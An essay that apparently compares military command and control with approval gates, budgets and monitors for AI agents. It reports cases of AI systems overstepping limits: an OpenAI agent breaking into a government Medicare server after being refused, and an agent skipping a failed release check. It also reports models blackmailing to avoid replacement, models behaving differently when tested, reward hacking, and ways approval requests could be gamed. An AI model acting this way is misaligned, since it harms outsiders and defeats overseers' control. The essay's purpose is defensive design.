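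The breach can't explain the whole response. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, shows that Australia was already developing AI standards. Albanese also complained about the delay, so OpenAI could probably have reduced *E* by telling the right person in August. The new standards would apply to every company with frontier models in Australia, so much of the cost will fall on others. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate what such an action can cost.

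The case is a poor example of escalation in the military sense because it involved no conflict between states. But if Australian officials had detected the intrusion in June without knowing its source, they could have suspected a foreign intelligence service. Instead, their systems missed the breach, and they learned of it from OpenAI.

### What agent rules catch and miss

Anthropic's block rules for auto mode cover part of this problem, because they limit where data may go and whose resources the agent may alter. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but a company using the agent can add its own servers and services. The rules also cover attempts to get around safety checks. In one incident Anthropic logged, a software release failed a check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped it.

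The Medicare agent was also refused and found another way in. Auto mode's classifier would probably have blocked the instructions to the server, because a request to research spending doesn't authorise anyone to run commands on a government machine. It would be harder to catch an agent that guessed the address of a private file and opened it, because the call would look much like ordinary browsing. A rule about where data is sent applies to data leaving the company, but this agent would be bringing someone else's data in.

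Irreversible and escalatory actions also differ in who can permit them. It makes sense to let a user override a block rule to delete their own branch, since they bear much of the loss if the deletion is a mistake. But if a user tells an agent to get the Medicare figures by any means, the Australian government would object just as much. Escalatory actions need approval from someone who can speak for the whole company, and some also need permission from the outsider they affect.

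A company could improve its approval rules by having an agent refer the matter to a person when someone else's system refuses its request, before it tries a different route. This rule doesn't require predicting anyone's reaction, and software can easily detect a refusal. Many refusals have innocent causes, such as an expired link, so the company would have to exclude those or accept extra requests for approval. The rule would have applied to the Medicare agent before it did anything that Albanese later complained about.

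Proposals for military agents also tend to focus on reversibility. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for each agent. Every tool call receives a score between 0 and 1, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop until a human authorises it to continue. The budget catches a series of small, individually authorised steps that together become impossible to undo, even when a check on each action alone would miss the problem.

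Sahoo illustrates the design with an imagined mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5, and the group has 25. When an enemy feeds the drones false data and one of them only partly obeys a correction, the system restricts all eight to reversible actions. A drone that flies closer to the far bank can always turn back, but troops there may still shoot at it or prepare for an attack. The scenario charges some movement to the budget, but none of the six measures of control that Sahoo combines estimates how the other side will interpret that movement. The restricted mode could therefore permit the most provocative move available.

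### Language models in simulated crises

If approvers have to predict how other people will react, a company or government might be tempted to have a language model do the approving. Researchers have tested how models behave in invented international crises, but mostly as decision-makers rather than approvers.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (January 2024). In each run, one of five models controlled all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The runs started from a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which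 no sensible company would have trusted with real decisions. These models are now several generations old.

The first study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have escalated just as much. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, added a human comparison. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulating such teams answered the same questions. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

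Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pairing and one for each model against a copy of itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave in completely to its opponent, although some temporarily reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. In 86% of the games, an action went further than the model had intended, which is the kind of accident Schelling had in mind.

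Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and the models were given nuclear options and faced no real consequences. The results don't show how often a model would recommend escalation to an actual government, or whether a model can estimate *q* for an everyday action such as opening a file. But they give little support for letting a model alone approve an action that could widen a conflict, even if the model catches dangerous shell commands better than tired programmers do.

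### Official rules on human decisions

Governments have stated the human role most clearly for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions about nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first such statement, but it is a political commitment with no means of inspection. A US defence law passed the following month states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

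The American rule for other weapons is looser. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so that judgment can come mainly from the people who decide where, when and against what to use the weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exemptions include certain operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks.

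These rules are based on the kind of weapon, but whether an action escalates a conflict depends on how the other side reacts. An AI system that recommended raising the alert level of conventional bombers, or sent an unarmed drone along a disputed border, might fall outside all of them. The nearest official equivalent to the *q*·*E* term is in President Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations, which included harm to foreign relations among its reasons for requiring the president's approval.

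## What can be done when waiting for approval is itself dangerous?

Holding an action for approval is safe only if the delay does little harm. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because they must always work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never otherwise. Feaver analysed this always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). A code lock helps prevent unauthorised firing, but it also stops a crew from firing when it should if the crew has lost contact with everyone who knows the code. Giving the crew the code avoids that problem but lets it fire without authorisation.

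Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, that civilians keep tighter control over nuclear weapons than over other weapons. This makes "always" even harder to meet, because if only the president can give the order, an enemy could disarm the country by killing the president.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower used *pre-delegation*, giving permission in advance to take a grave action if stated conditions arose. In the late 1950s he authorised a few top commanders to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes how Eisenhower kept tightening the wording so that no officer would assume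 the authority by accident. The authority applied only when an enemy put American territory or a major American force in danger of destruction, not in minor clashes, and it lapsed as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or a successor.

The 1957 *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (The President and the Bomb) also restricted commanders to necessary weapons and military targets, and required them to report any use at once. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* (Office of the Historian) includes an instruction to warn manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached the target area. Bombers, unlike missiles, can turn back after launch, so part of the response remained reversible for a few hours.

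Pre-delegation left legal authority with the president and cost almost nothing compared with the alternatives. The legal line of succession might have moved too slowly in a nuclear war, and few of the officials in it would have known the war plans. Passing command down through the military ranks could have left several people acting as president if communications returned and then failed again.

The main danger of authorising a commander in advance to launch without waiting for approval is that the commander must hold everything needed for a launch, including whatever convinces crews that an order is genuine. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander can also make an unauthorised order look authorised. A code lock that prevented this would also prevent the authorised launch.

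The conditions can also be looser than they sound. Except where they mentioned missiles, Eisenhower's instructions didn't distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so a conventional invasion of West Germany could have allowed the American commander in Europe to start a nuclear war. Another condition, losing contact with the president, could be met often. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, reportedly lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and he passed similar authority to officers below him. Commanders may also want to act sooner than civilians would, even before an attack. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

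Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that when states delegate authority to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, nuclear war becomes harder to avoid. The case for delegation is stronger for defensive weapons. Nuclear air-defence missiles would have had only minutes to work, and they would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, so unauthorised use would have put less pressure on the Soviet Union to retaliate. Documents released by the National Security Archive show that presidents accepted almost automatic use against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. This fits the hypothesis that close control matters most where an act could widen a conflict. But no commander ever used the delegated authority, so nobody knows how well the conditions on it would have worked in a real attack.

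### An outage at night

Suppose the software company also has an agent that looks after its servers. At three in the morning, a faulty new feature begins writing enormous log files. When one server's disk fills up, the server stops and its work moves to the next server, whose disk starts to fill as well. The agent could free space by deleting old files, but deletion requires approval and the engineer on call isn't answering.

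Many agents would wait. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examines the programs that carry out a model's tool calls and pass its requests to a person. Four of the five programs tested on this point waited for an answer with no time limit. Waiting protects the files but lets the outage spread.

Acting without approval can be worse, though. Dai, Yan and colleagues argue in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) that a wrong repair often does more harm than no repair. In their example, restarting a database and clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies) each have a 70% chance of fixing a fault. But the restart affects far more of the system and is much harder to reverse, so an agent that compares only the chances of success would treat two very different risks as equal.

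Current agents still make many mistakes in this work. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested models on 20 outages in real open-source applications. The best model passed 64.3% of the time, and the failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and unsafe changes that broke something else. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) reports 300 successful runs by an agent that repairs a search database with no human involved, but doesn't compare them with a count of failed runs. Each run took about 30 tool calls in 150 seconds, or about one every five seconds, so even an engineer at the keyboard couldn't practically have approved each call.

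The earlier rule for asking can take account of the delay. If *h* is the harm done by each minute of waiting and *t* is the number of minutes until someone answers, asking is worthwhile when

*p*·*d*·[(1−*r*)*L* + *R*] > *c* + (1−*p*)·*f*·*V* + *h*·*t*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the deletion destroys irreplaceable files worth $100,000, and the engineer would catch 80% of such mistakes. Asking the engineer first saves $8,000 on average. If the outage costs $500 a minute and the engineer answers after 20 minutes, waiting costs $10,000, so the company would do better to let the agent delete the files without waiting.

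But the agent may be able to reduce the cost of waiting. If it can switch off the faulty feature, the disks stop filling, and the company loses perhaps $20 a minute because some customers can't use the feature. A twenty-minute wait then costs $400, and asking about the deletion is clearly worthwhile again. The company should therefore look for a step that reduces losses during the wait before giving the agent permission to do something permanent.

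### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement let a soldier under fire respond without radioing for permission. Feaver and Geers apply the idea to cyberattacks, which can do their damage before a commander has examined the evidence. The further a response reaches outside the defender's own network, the stronger the justification it needs. Defenders can block harmful traffic even if they don't know who sent it. If the attack comes from a foreign network, they should preferably ask that country's authorities for help. They can strike the attacking computer only if help isn't available in time and the harm would be irreparable. Significant retaliation has to wait until someone has identified the attacker.

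A company can write similar rules for its agent. A usable rule would let the agent switch off any feature released in the past week if more than a fifth of orders fail for three minutes. It would also specify who receives the report and when the permission ends. An instruction like "fix serious outages" is too vague. Felt's experience suggests checking how often the conditions are likely to hold. If the on-call engineer regularly takes ten minutes to answer, a rule that applies after five minutes of silence would apply almost every night.

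The agent also needs access to whatever the rule lets it change, and it has this access before an emergency begins. An attacker who takes over the agent could use this access at any time, or could meet the rule's conditions by deliberately making orders fail. A separate program should therefore check the conditions and grant access only while they hold. This is safer than pre-delegation to a commander, because the agent can't authorise itself.

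*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may take only reversible steps on its own, such as isolating an email or cutting off a user's session. A human must approve wiping data or destroying a login credential. The agent must supply a script to reverse each step it proposes, and it first tests the step on a simulated copy of the network, partly to avoid cutting off a server that everything else depends on. The rule is easy to enforce, but reversible steps can still do harm. If a doctor is locked out of a hospital system for an hour, restoring access doesn't make up for the lost time.

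Fixed conditions work badly when nobody foresaw the situation. The company could have a precise rule for orders that fail but none for orders that go through at the wrong price.

### Giving the aim, or approving the plan

*Mission command* handles unforeseen situations better. The superior states the aim and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the means. An essay in The American Interest traces the American version to the German army, which let small units and later tank forces act on general orders. The US Army added the idea to its 1986 field manual after concluding that command in Vietnam had been too centralised. The essay credits it with successes in the 1991 Gulf War and in the capture of Baghdad in 2003, where commanders took opportunities that their superiors hadn't expected. Two quick victories over weaker opponents are limited evidence that the method works, but they illustrate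 its purpose.

The essay also gives examples of too much freedom. The younger Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the German general staff in 1914, and Japan's Kwantung Army in Manchuria in the early 1930s in effect made their countries' foreign policy, with disastrous results. Commanders who are free to choose their means can end up choosing their country's aims as well, if those means might start a war. OpenAI's Medicare agent went wrong in a similar way on a smaller scale when it chose to break into a government server to complete a legitimate research task. An order to the company's night agent would need to set limits as well as an aim, for example: "Keep orders going through until seven. You may switch off features and move work between servers, but don't delete customer data or touch anyone else's systems."

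Officers also need the essay's "freedom to fail", because people who fear punishment for every bad decision stop taking initiative. The company can give an agent this freedom too, but only for mistakes that somebody can repair.

Approving a plan gives an agent narrower freedom. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent whose plan exceeds a risk threshold stops while a person reads a summary and accepts or rejects the plan. If the plan is accepted, the agent can carry out its steps without asking about each one. A reviewer can also notice that a step that looks sensible alone makes no sense as part of the whole, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. However, the summary may leave out a dangerous detail.

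Approved plans also go out of date. The engineer might approve a restart of the second server at 3:10, when the first is down and the third is healthy. If the third fails at 3:15, restarting the second takes the whole shop offline. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes that when an approval comes late, the system should record it, then check the action again against the rules and the current situation before releasing it. The same check before each risky step of a plan would catch the third server's failure, if someone had written a rule requiring at least one healthy server.

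### When nobody answers

A request with a time limit needs a default for when no one responds in time. The agent can stop, let the request expire and get on with other work, or take the safest reversible step. The first two are common in published designs. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the system ends the action or keeps holding it when a request times out. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) leaves the choice of a safe default to the organisation's policy. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets the agent do other tasks while one request is pending, so a single risky action doesn't hold up the whole job.

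The safe default when nobody answers depends on what happens without the action. If nobody approves the customer announcement from the earlier example, letting the request expire delays the announcement by a day. If nobody answers during the spreading outage, more servers will fail if the agent stops, so the better default is to switch off the new feature and leave the request to delete files open. Treating silence as approval would be a poor choice for any serious action, because the agent, or an attacker controlling it, could get approval by asking when everyone was asleep.

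Joshi objects to any automatic answer because a timeout decides on the person's behalf, and suggests a single reminder as one alternative. If the system knows that nobody is present, Joshi would have it refuse at once and tell the agent why, since an agent that reads only "denied" may look for a way around the refusal. The explanation also makes clear that nobody has decided against the action. An engineer who slept through a deletion request hasn't judged the deletion to be dangerous, and the next person on duty should still be able to approve it. Joshi's recommendations come mostly from building one such program, and Joshi describes the rule about refusing at once as reasoned rather than fully tested.

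In Sahoo's proposal for military agents, the commander and the agent confirm at fixed intervals that they share the same picture of the mission. If they miss a check-in, the agent may take only reversible actions until they restore contact. This default is cautious, but an enemy can deliberately trigger it by jamming the radio. Sahoo recognises the general problem and suggests varying and hiding the thresholds for restrictions. The permitted actions should also exclude provocative ones, even if they are reversible.

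### A budget for small steps

An agent acting alone can do great harm without taking any single step that looks grave. Deleting one old log file at night matters little, but deleting several hundred could leave nobody able to work out what caused the outage. Sahoo's irreversibility budget, published in March 2026, limits the total. If *s*(*a*) is the score of tool call *a*, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for transmitting permission to release a weapon, then after *t* calls the agent has used

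*I*(*t*) = *s*(*a*₁) + *s*(*a*₂) + … + *s*(*a*ₜ)

The agent must pause for a human when its running total, *I*(*t*), reaches its limit. With a limit of 5, it would pause after 100 steps that score 0.05 each. A group of agents also has a limit on the sum of its members' totals. In Sahoo's river-crossing example, each of the eight drones has a limit of 5, but the group must pause when their combined total reaches 25, an average of just over 3 each.

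Under the formula alone, a drone could take five completely irreversible actions before it has to pause. The paper's detailed budget rules add no separate check on single actions. They also count calls only after the agent has executed them, so a drone that had used 4.9 could take one more completely irreversible action and finish at 5.9.

Another part of the framework reduces this gap. It measures human control partly by the share of the budget remaining, and allows only reversible actions when that share falls below 60%. Two fully irreversible acts would leave a drone with exactly 60%, so it could still take a third such act before the restriction applied. But even one unauthorised weapon release would be too many, and a military would presumably forbid it under other rules. The budget needs a similar rule alongside it. A simple version would require approval for every action that scores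 above 0.5, and would add each score to the total before the action runs.

Other systems already combine the two kinds of limit. Kang and colleagues' checker produces both a hard gate and a cumulative loss for a series of actions. Dai and colleagues set limits on how widely each repair may spread, how hard it may be to reverse and how uncertain the prediction may be, as well as an overall limit on the rate of wrong repairs. If no repair passes, their system refers the decision to a person or waits for more evidence. They tested it with artificial faults in a ticket-booking application:

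| Method | Incidents resolved | Wrong repairs | Decisions referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of repairs | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Full system without the limits on single repairs | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full system did best, but it referred more than a third of its decisions, and incidents that a person resolved after a referral counted as successes. Referrals would have helped little at night with nobody awake to handle them. The system also missed its target of keeping wrong repairs to 10%.

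Sahoo's drone scenario is an illustration, and nobody has tested the budget it describes. The system restricts the drones because the agents and the commander believe different things about a false target, not because the budget is running out. At that point, 71% of it remains. The overall control score ends at 0.86, and since that score equals the lowest of its six parts, at least 86% of the budget must remain by then. A running total of irreversible acts can't fall, so the remaining share could only have risen if the commander enlarged the budget, but the scenario includes no such step.

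*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a related design, but only in simulation. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered losses in a day. When a price alert prompted all of them to buy at once, gates that checked each order separately approved every purchase, and losses averaged 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, losses reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs. It deducted 52% of each order's value before the purchase went through, a figure chosen so that the actual loss would exceed the deduction only one time in twenty. At that rate, the budget covers at most nine $50,000 orders.

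The protection let through only 14% of the purchases prompted by the alert, and afterwards ordinary purchases had to wait for a new budget period. An outage could use up an agent's budget in the same way, just when the agent's repairs were most needed. Mohammadi suggests that someone with authority grant a separate, recorded allowance for such cases. A company could agree in advance on an allowance for night emergencies.

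The budget also failed when the system deducted the wrong amounts from it. If the system deducted half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. If the alert also made purchases harder to recover, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, because many orders went bad together. Mohammadi therefore thinks that simple addition, as in Sahoo's formula, suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large fleet. *CASEL* (2026), which keeps a running total of risk for a single agent, notes that expected losses can be added even when errors are related. But the chance of a very large loss depends on how likely the errors are to happen together.

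### Choosing what the agent may do

A company can decide in advance how its agent should handle an urgent action by working through these steps:

1. Consider who might respond. If the action affects someone else's system or could provoke an outsider, urgency alone shouldn't authorise it. The agent needs permission in advance from someone who can speak for the company and, where possible, from the outsider. Otherwise it should limit the damage on its own side.
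2. Compare the harm from waiting with the time an answer will take. If a person who understands the problem can answer before the harm becomes serious, the agent should ask. For a long job, asking about the plan is usually better than asking about each step.
3. Look for a reversible step that slows the harm. If a tested one exists, the agent should take it, notify someone and keep the request for the larger action open.
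4. If no such step exists and the larger action can't be undone, allow it only under a written rule for that exact kind of action. The rule should state the conditions, the most the agent may do, when the permission ends and who gets the report. If the people who would normally approve the action can't agree on such a rule, the default should be to wait.
5. Limit the total. Every action that the agent takes alone should count towards a budget shared with the company's other agents, and the system should check the budget before the action runs.

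Mission orders fit best where there are many possible repairs, most of them are reversible, and none is likely to provoke anyone. For the outage at three in the morning, the procedure could lead to these rules:

| Possible action | Can the company undo it? | Might an outsider respond? | Rule if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the new feature | Yes, by changing one setting | A few customers may complain | Do it at once and notify the engineer |
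| Return to last week's release | Usually, unless the new one changed the database | Unlikely | Do it if orders still fail after five minutes and the database is unchanged |
| Delete old files | Only if another copy exists | Unlikely | Wait while the feature is off; otherwise delete only listed types of temporary file, up to a fixed total |
| Use an old password to restart a supplier's server | Perhaps | Very likely | Never do it; alert the supplier |

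The agent should leave the supplier's server alone, even if it could be the real cause of an outage and restarting it might be the fastest repair. The supplier may see the login as a break-in and may know of a reason not to restart the server. The company can prepare for such an outage by agreeing on an emergency contact with the supplier.

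## How far does the comparison between soldiers and AI agents hold?

Armies developed rules of engagement and mission command for people, who have careers to protect and opinions about the war. A company that borrows these methods for software has to check whether they depend on such motives. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that delegation has three costs. The principal pays for monitoring, the agent pays for assurances of good conduct (*bonding*), and the principal still loses some value because the agent makes different decisions than the principal would have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this framework to AI. An AI agent's bonding consists of built-in limits on what it can do. If a company lets its agent delete branches without asking, it spends less on monitoring but loses more to wrong deletions.

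### Disloyalty and mistakes

In Feaver's model, a military agent shirks because it prefers a different policy, as when an air force knowingly bombs railway yards that the government has forbidden it to bomb. Anthropic gives four reasons why a programming agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go too far in trying to help, misjudge what an action will affect (for example, by mistaking a shared server for a test machine), follow an attacker's hidden instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, and it tuned its classifier to the first two problems.

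*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) similarly distinguishes between harm caused by human agents, which often comes from their motives, and harm caused by AI agents, which often comes from a lack of competence. A chief executive may put their own interests before the shareholders', for example, while an AI customer-service agent may misstate a company's refund policy in an unfamiliar case without gaining anything from the error.

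Military organizations and AI agents can fill gaps in vague orders for different reasons. The US Air Force wanted to keep space operations for itself, but in 2019 Congress created a separate Space Force. Harnly found that the law left enough details open for the Air Force to build the new service the way it preferred. An agent told to "clean up old branches" also fills in missing details, but usually by guessing what the user wants. Asking "which branches?" would probably resolve the ambiguity, because the agent has no reason to avoid the answer.

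An AI agent with a badly specified goal can still act as if its preferences conflicted with its designer's. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) accepts that the two share a goal in principle, since the designer sets it. But designers can't specify everything they care about, just as no one can write a contract that covers every possibility. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race. When a system's reward differs from what people want, each side can do better at the other's expense, even if the system has no larger plan.

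*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) goes further and argues that AI agents can hide both their actions and their aims. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The experiment shows that models can act against their principals when the two sides' goals conflict, but simulated crises can't show how often this happens in ordinary work. OpenAI's Medicare agent fits either account. It was still trying to finish its research task, but it got around a refusal much as a disobedient officer might.

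An approval gate can stop a dangerous action whatever caused it. Anthropic notes that a model hiding bad intentions still gets caught if its action breaks a block rule. The cause matters more when the agent itself decides when to ask. An agent that is merely unsure can usefully refer a decision to its user. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to seek human input might be a sign of good aims, because a well-aligned agent loses less by being overruled. But they warn against just counting requests, since a strategic agent could ask about actions it expects people to approve and take others without asking. A company that can't rule this out should have a fixed rule outside the agent decide which actions to hold.

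### Punishment and restriction

In Feaver's model, officers obey when the punishment they expect outweighs what they would gain by shirking. Kolt doubts that fines, prison or disgrace can deter software that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. A developer could train an agent to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that punishment is meant to control. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

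Rauba and colleagues use a gold mine to show how incentives work on people. The owner can't see whether a miner works hard. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, and the owner makes $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's average profit to about $1,433, but the scheme fails if the worker doesn't want the money.

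They reply that developers explicitly train AI agents to pursue objectives, so a model built on incentives may suit software better than people. This is a good argument about training, because a developer can use records of blocked actions to make the next version less likely to attempt them. It is a weaker argument about an agent already in use, because the prospect of a later audit won't necessarily improve its conduct now. Rauba and colleagues note that some models do try to work out whether they are being tested and behave accordingly. These models' good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence of how they behave the rest of the time.

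Restrictions work on both soldiers and AI agents, but in different ways. Losing autonomy punishes officers only if they want autonomy, and Harnly found that the Air Force doesn't always want more of it. Taking away an agent's email tool stops it from sending email whether or not it has any preference about the tool.

After-the-fact review is therefore less useful to a company than to a defence ministry. A ministry can leave many decisions to officers and inspect them later, because officers who expect an inspection tend to take more care. A company can review its agent's actions later and then repair damage, write a better rule or retrain the model, but it cannot bring back an irreplaceable branch. Irreversible actions need a control that works beforehand. Penalties can still influence the people responsible for the agent, and Kolt makes liability one of three principles for governing AI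 agents. A company that expects to pay for a breach has a reason to require human approval.

### What close control costs an army

Drones and live video made it much easier for senior officers to supervise a battle. In *Tactical Generals*, Singer (2009) describes a four-star general who watched a compound for two hours, ordered a strike on it and chose the size of the bomb. Singer writes mainly about generals who supervise troops, but civilians who take over an officer's decisions risk the same problems.

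Close control caused delays. An Air Force officer told Singer that information that could have saved lives "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours". It also deprived junior officers of practice. A former drone squadron commander feared that lieutenants who grew up deferring to headquarters would become generals without ever having made such decisions themselves. A four-star general doing a captain's work also had less time for his own, which no captain could do for him.

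Economic theory suggests another drawback. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whose model Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise, showed that subordinates have less reason to investigate a problem if a superior has both the right to overrule them and the information to do it. A superior can therefore sometimes get better work by staying uninformed. *Technology-Enabled Mission Command*, published by War on the Rocks, argues more hopefully that armies can use modern technology to support decentralised command if they apply it prudently. For example, captains may need fewer orders if they can see the same map as their general.

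Most of these drawbacks are much smaller for software. A blocked deletion doesn't discourage an agent from working hard on its next task, and an agent doesn't need years of practice before promotion. However, training could produce something like lost initiative. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing quickly and every request for approval slows it down, the agent may learn to avoid useful actions that require approval, or to look for versions that don't. Approvals also delay agents just as they delay soldiers, and they still take supervisors away from other work, as when an engineer spends the morning approving commands instead of designing the product.

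### Commanders who bargain over resources

Coletta and Feaver also predicted that better monitoring technology would lead to more tacit bargaining between presidents and commanders over how many resources the president commits to a crisis. As presidents see more of an operation, commanders feel their autonomy disappearing. A commander who expects the White House to question every move might, for example, press for a larger force at the outset, when the president still needs military advice and cooperation.

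They supported the argument by comparing limited uses of American force from different technological eras. Such a comparison can show that bargaining changed along with monitoring, but it can't isolate the effect of the technology, because presidents, opponents and public attitudes to casualties also differ between eras.

This prediction doesn't transfer easily to software. An AI agent normally has no budget to defend and no career that depends on the size of its force. But engineers who find an approval gate irritating may bargain for broad standing permissions before they agree to use the agent at all, and a company that grants them will monitor the agent less well in practice than on paper. An agent that asked for more access than its task required would more closely resemble Coletta and Feaver's commander, though the request could equally come from a mistake about what the task involves.

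### When a model can check every action

A person who spent eight seconds reviewing each of 10,000 ordinary tool calls would need about 22 hours, which would cost $2,000 at $90 an hour. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier blocked only about 40 calls per 10,000. Reviewing those 40 at the same pace would take just over five minutes and cost $8, plus the price of running the classifier. Its two stages read almost the same text, so the second can reuse most of the first one's processing.

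In Feaver's model, intrusive monitoring is worthwhile when obedience is worth more than the extra cost of monitoring. When that cost falls from 20 cents an action to a small fraction of a cent, a company no longer has to reserve close checks for the gravest actions and can have a model examine an ordinary file deletion as carefully as a payment. The military hypothesis that close supervision is worthwhile mainly when an action could widen a conflict therefore doesn't describe machine checks well. It remains plausible for human review because human attention is as scarce as before, though actions that could cause large private losses also warrant human review.

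Events that are easy to observe can still be misunderstood. During a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and mistook them for Americans, because their plan had put Americans there. Anthropic's classifier made a similar error when it treated a user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite shared history.

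Rauba and colleagues also argue that better technology will not let principals see everything. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and a person who checks every step of a long job may spend more time than the job would have taken. They add that if observation took no time or effort, there would be little reason to delegate. Their argument applies most strongly to judging whether a whole piece of work is sound. A classifier that only has to detect that a command deletes a database has an easier task.

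Kolt considers AI monitors promising but potentially dangerous, because they share the weaknesses of the agents they watch and because any failure could do wide damage once people rely on them. If a thousand agents use the same classifier, an attacker who finds one command it misjudges may be able to use it against all of them. A thousand human approvers would be less careful on average, but they wouldn't all make the same mistake. A company could use some of the time the classifier saves to have people review a random sample of the actions it allowed.

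A company should also resist the temptation Singer saw in the generals. Easier monitoring produces more to review, and if the company forwards every faint suspicion to its engineers, it will bring back the fatigue the classifier was supposed to relieve.

### Who knows what

In the historical cases, civilian review helped most when civilians could see a consequence that commanders couldn't. *Hamstrung* (Chávez and Gannon, 2023) describes an air strike on a hijacked fuel tanker stuck in an Afghan riverbed. Most of the casualties were civilians. President Hamid Karzai said the strike killed more than 90 people and asked why nobody had sent ground troops to recover the tanker instead. The forces involved knew how to destroy a tanker, but whether doing so would help win over the population was a political question.

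A software user is in a different position from a president. The user knows why the company wants its repository tidied but may not understand the command that does it. The agent understands the command but may not know that a colleague still needs a branch it would delete. The agent may also have read something the user never saw, such as a claim on a supplier's web page that the user would have recognised as false. Anthropic scans what the agent reads for signs of an attack and attaches a warning if it finds any, but the scan may miss a false claim that doesn't look like an attack.

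Some of what the approver knows is unwritten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for moving boxes with a person hired to do the same job. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the person walks around it because law and custom add terms that the contract left out. Today's language models have learned from human writing that people care about vases, but they are less likely to have learned one team's custom of keeping a former colleague's branches until the team leader has checked them.

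An approver therefore adds more to some decisions than to others:

| Question about the action | Who is likely to know | What the user's approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user mean the branches on the server? | The user | A great deal |
| Does this script do anything besides delete the branch? | A programmer or a second model | Little, if the user can't read the script |
| Does another copy of the branch exist? | Whoever can check the server and the backups | Little, unless the request shows the answer |
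| Would a supplier object to this login? | The supplier, or the manager who deals with it | Little, unless the user is that manager |

Truman's review of the Yalu raid supports sending only the first question to the user, because Truman, like the user, knew something that the people carrying out the action didn't. A company would do better to send each of the other three questions to someone who can answer it, or have the system look up the answer first.

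The best objection is that approval rests on authority as well as knowledge. Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong, and the owner of a code branch may likewise keep it for a poor reason. Asking the owner respects that right even if the agent can better judge whether the branch is useful. But a company shouldn't count this approval as a safety check, because having authority doesn't help an owner catch a mistake in a command they can't read.

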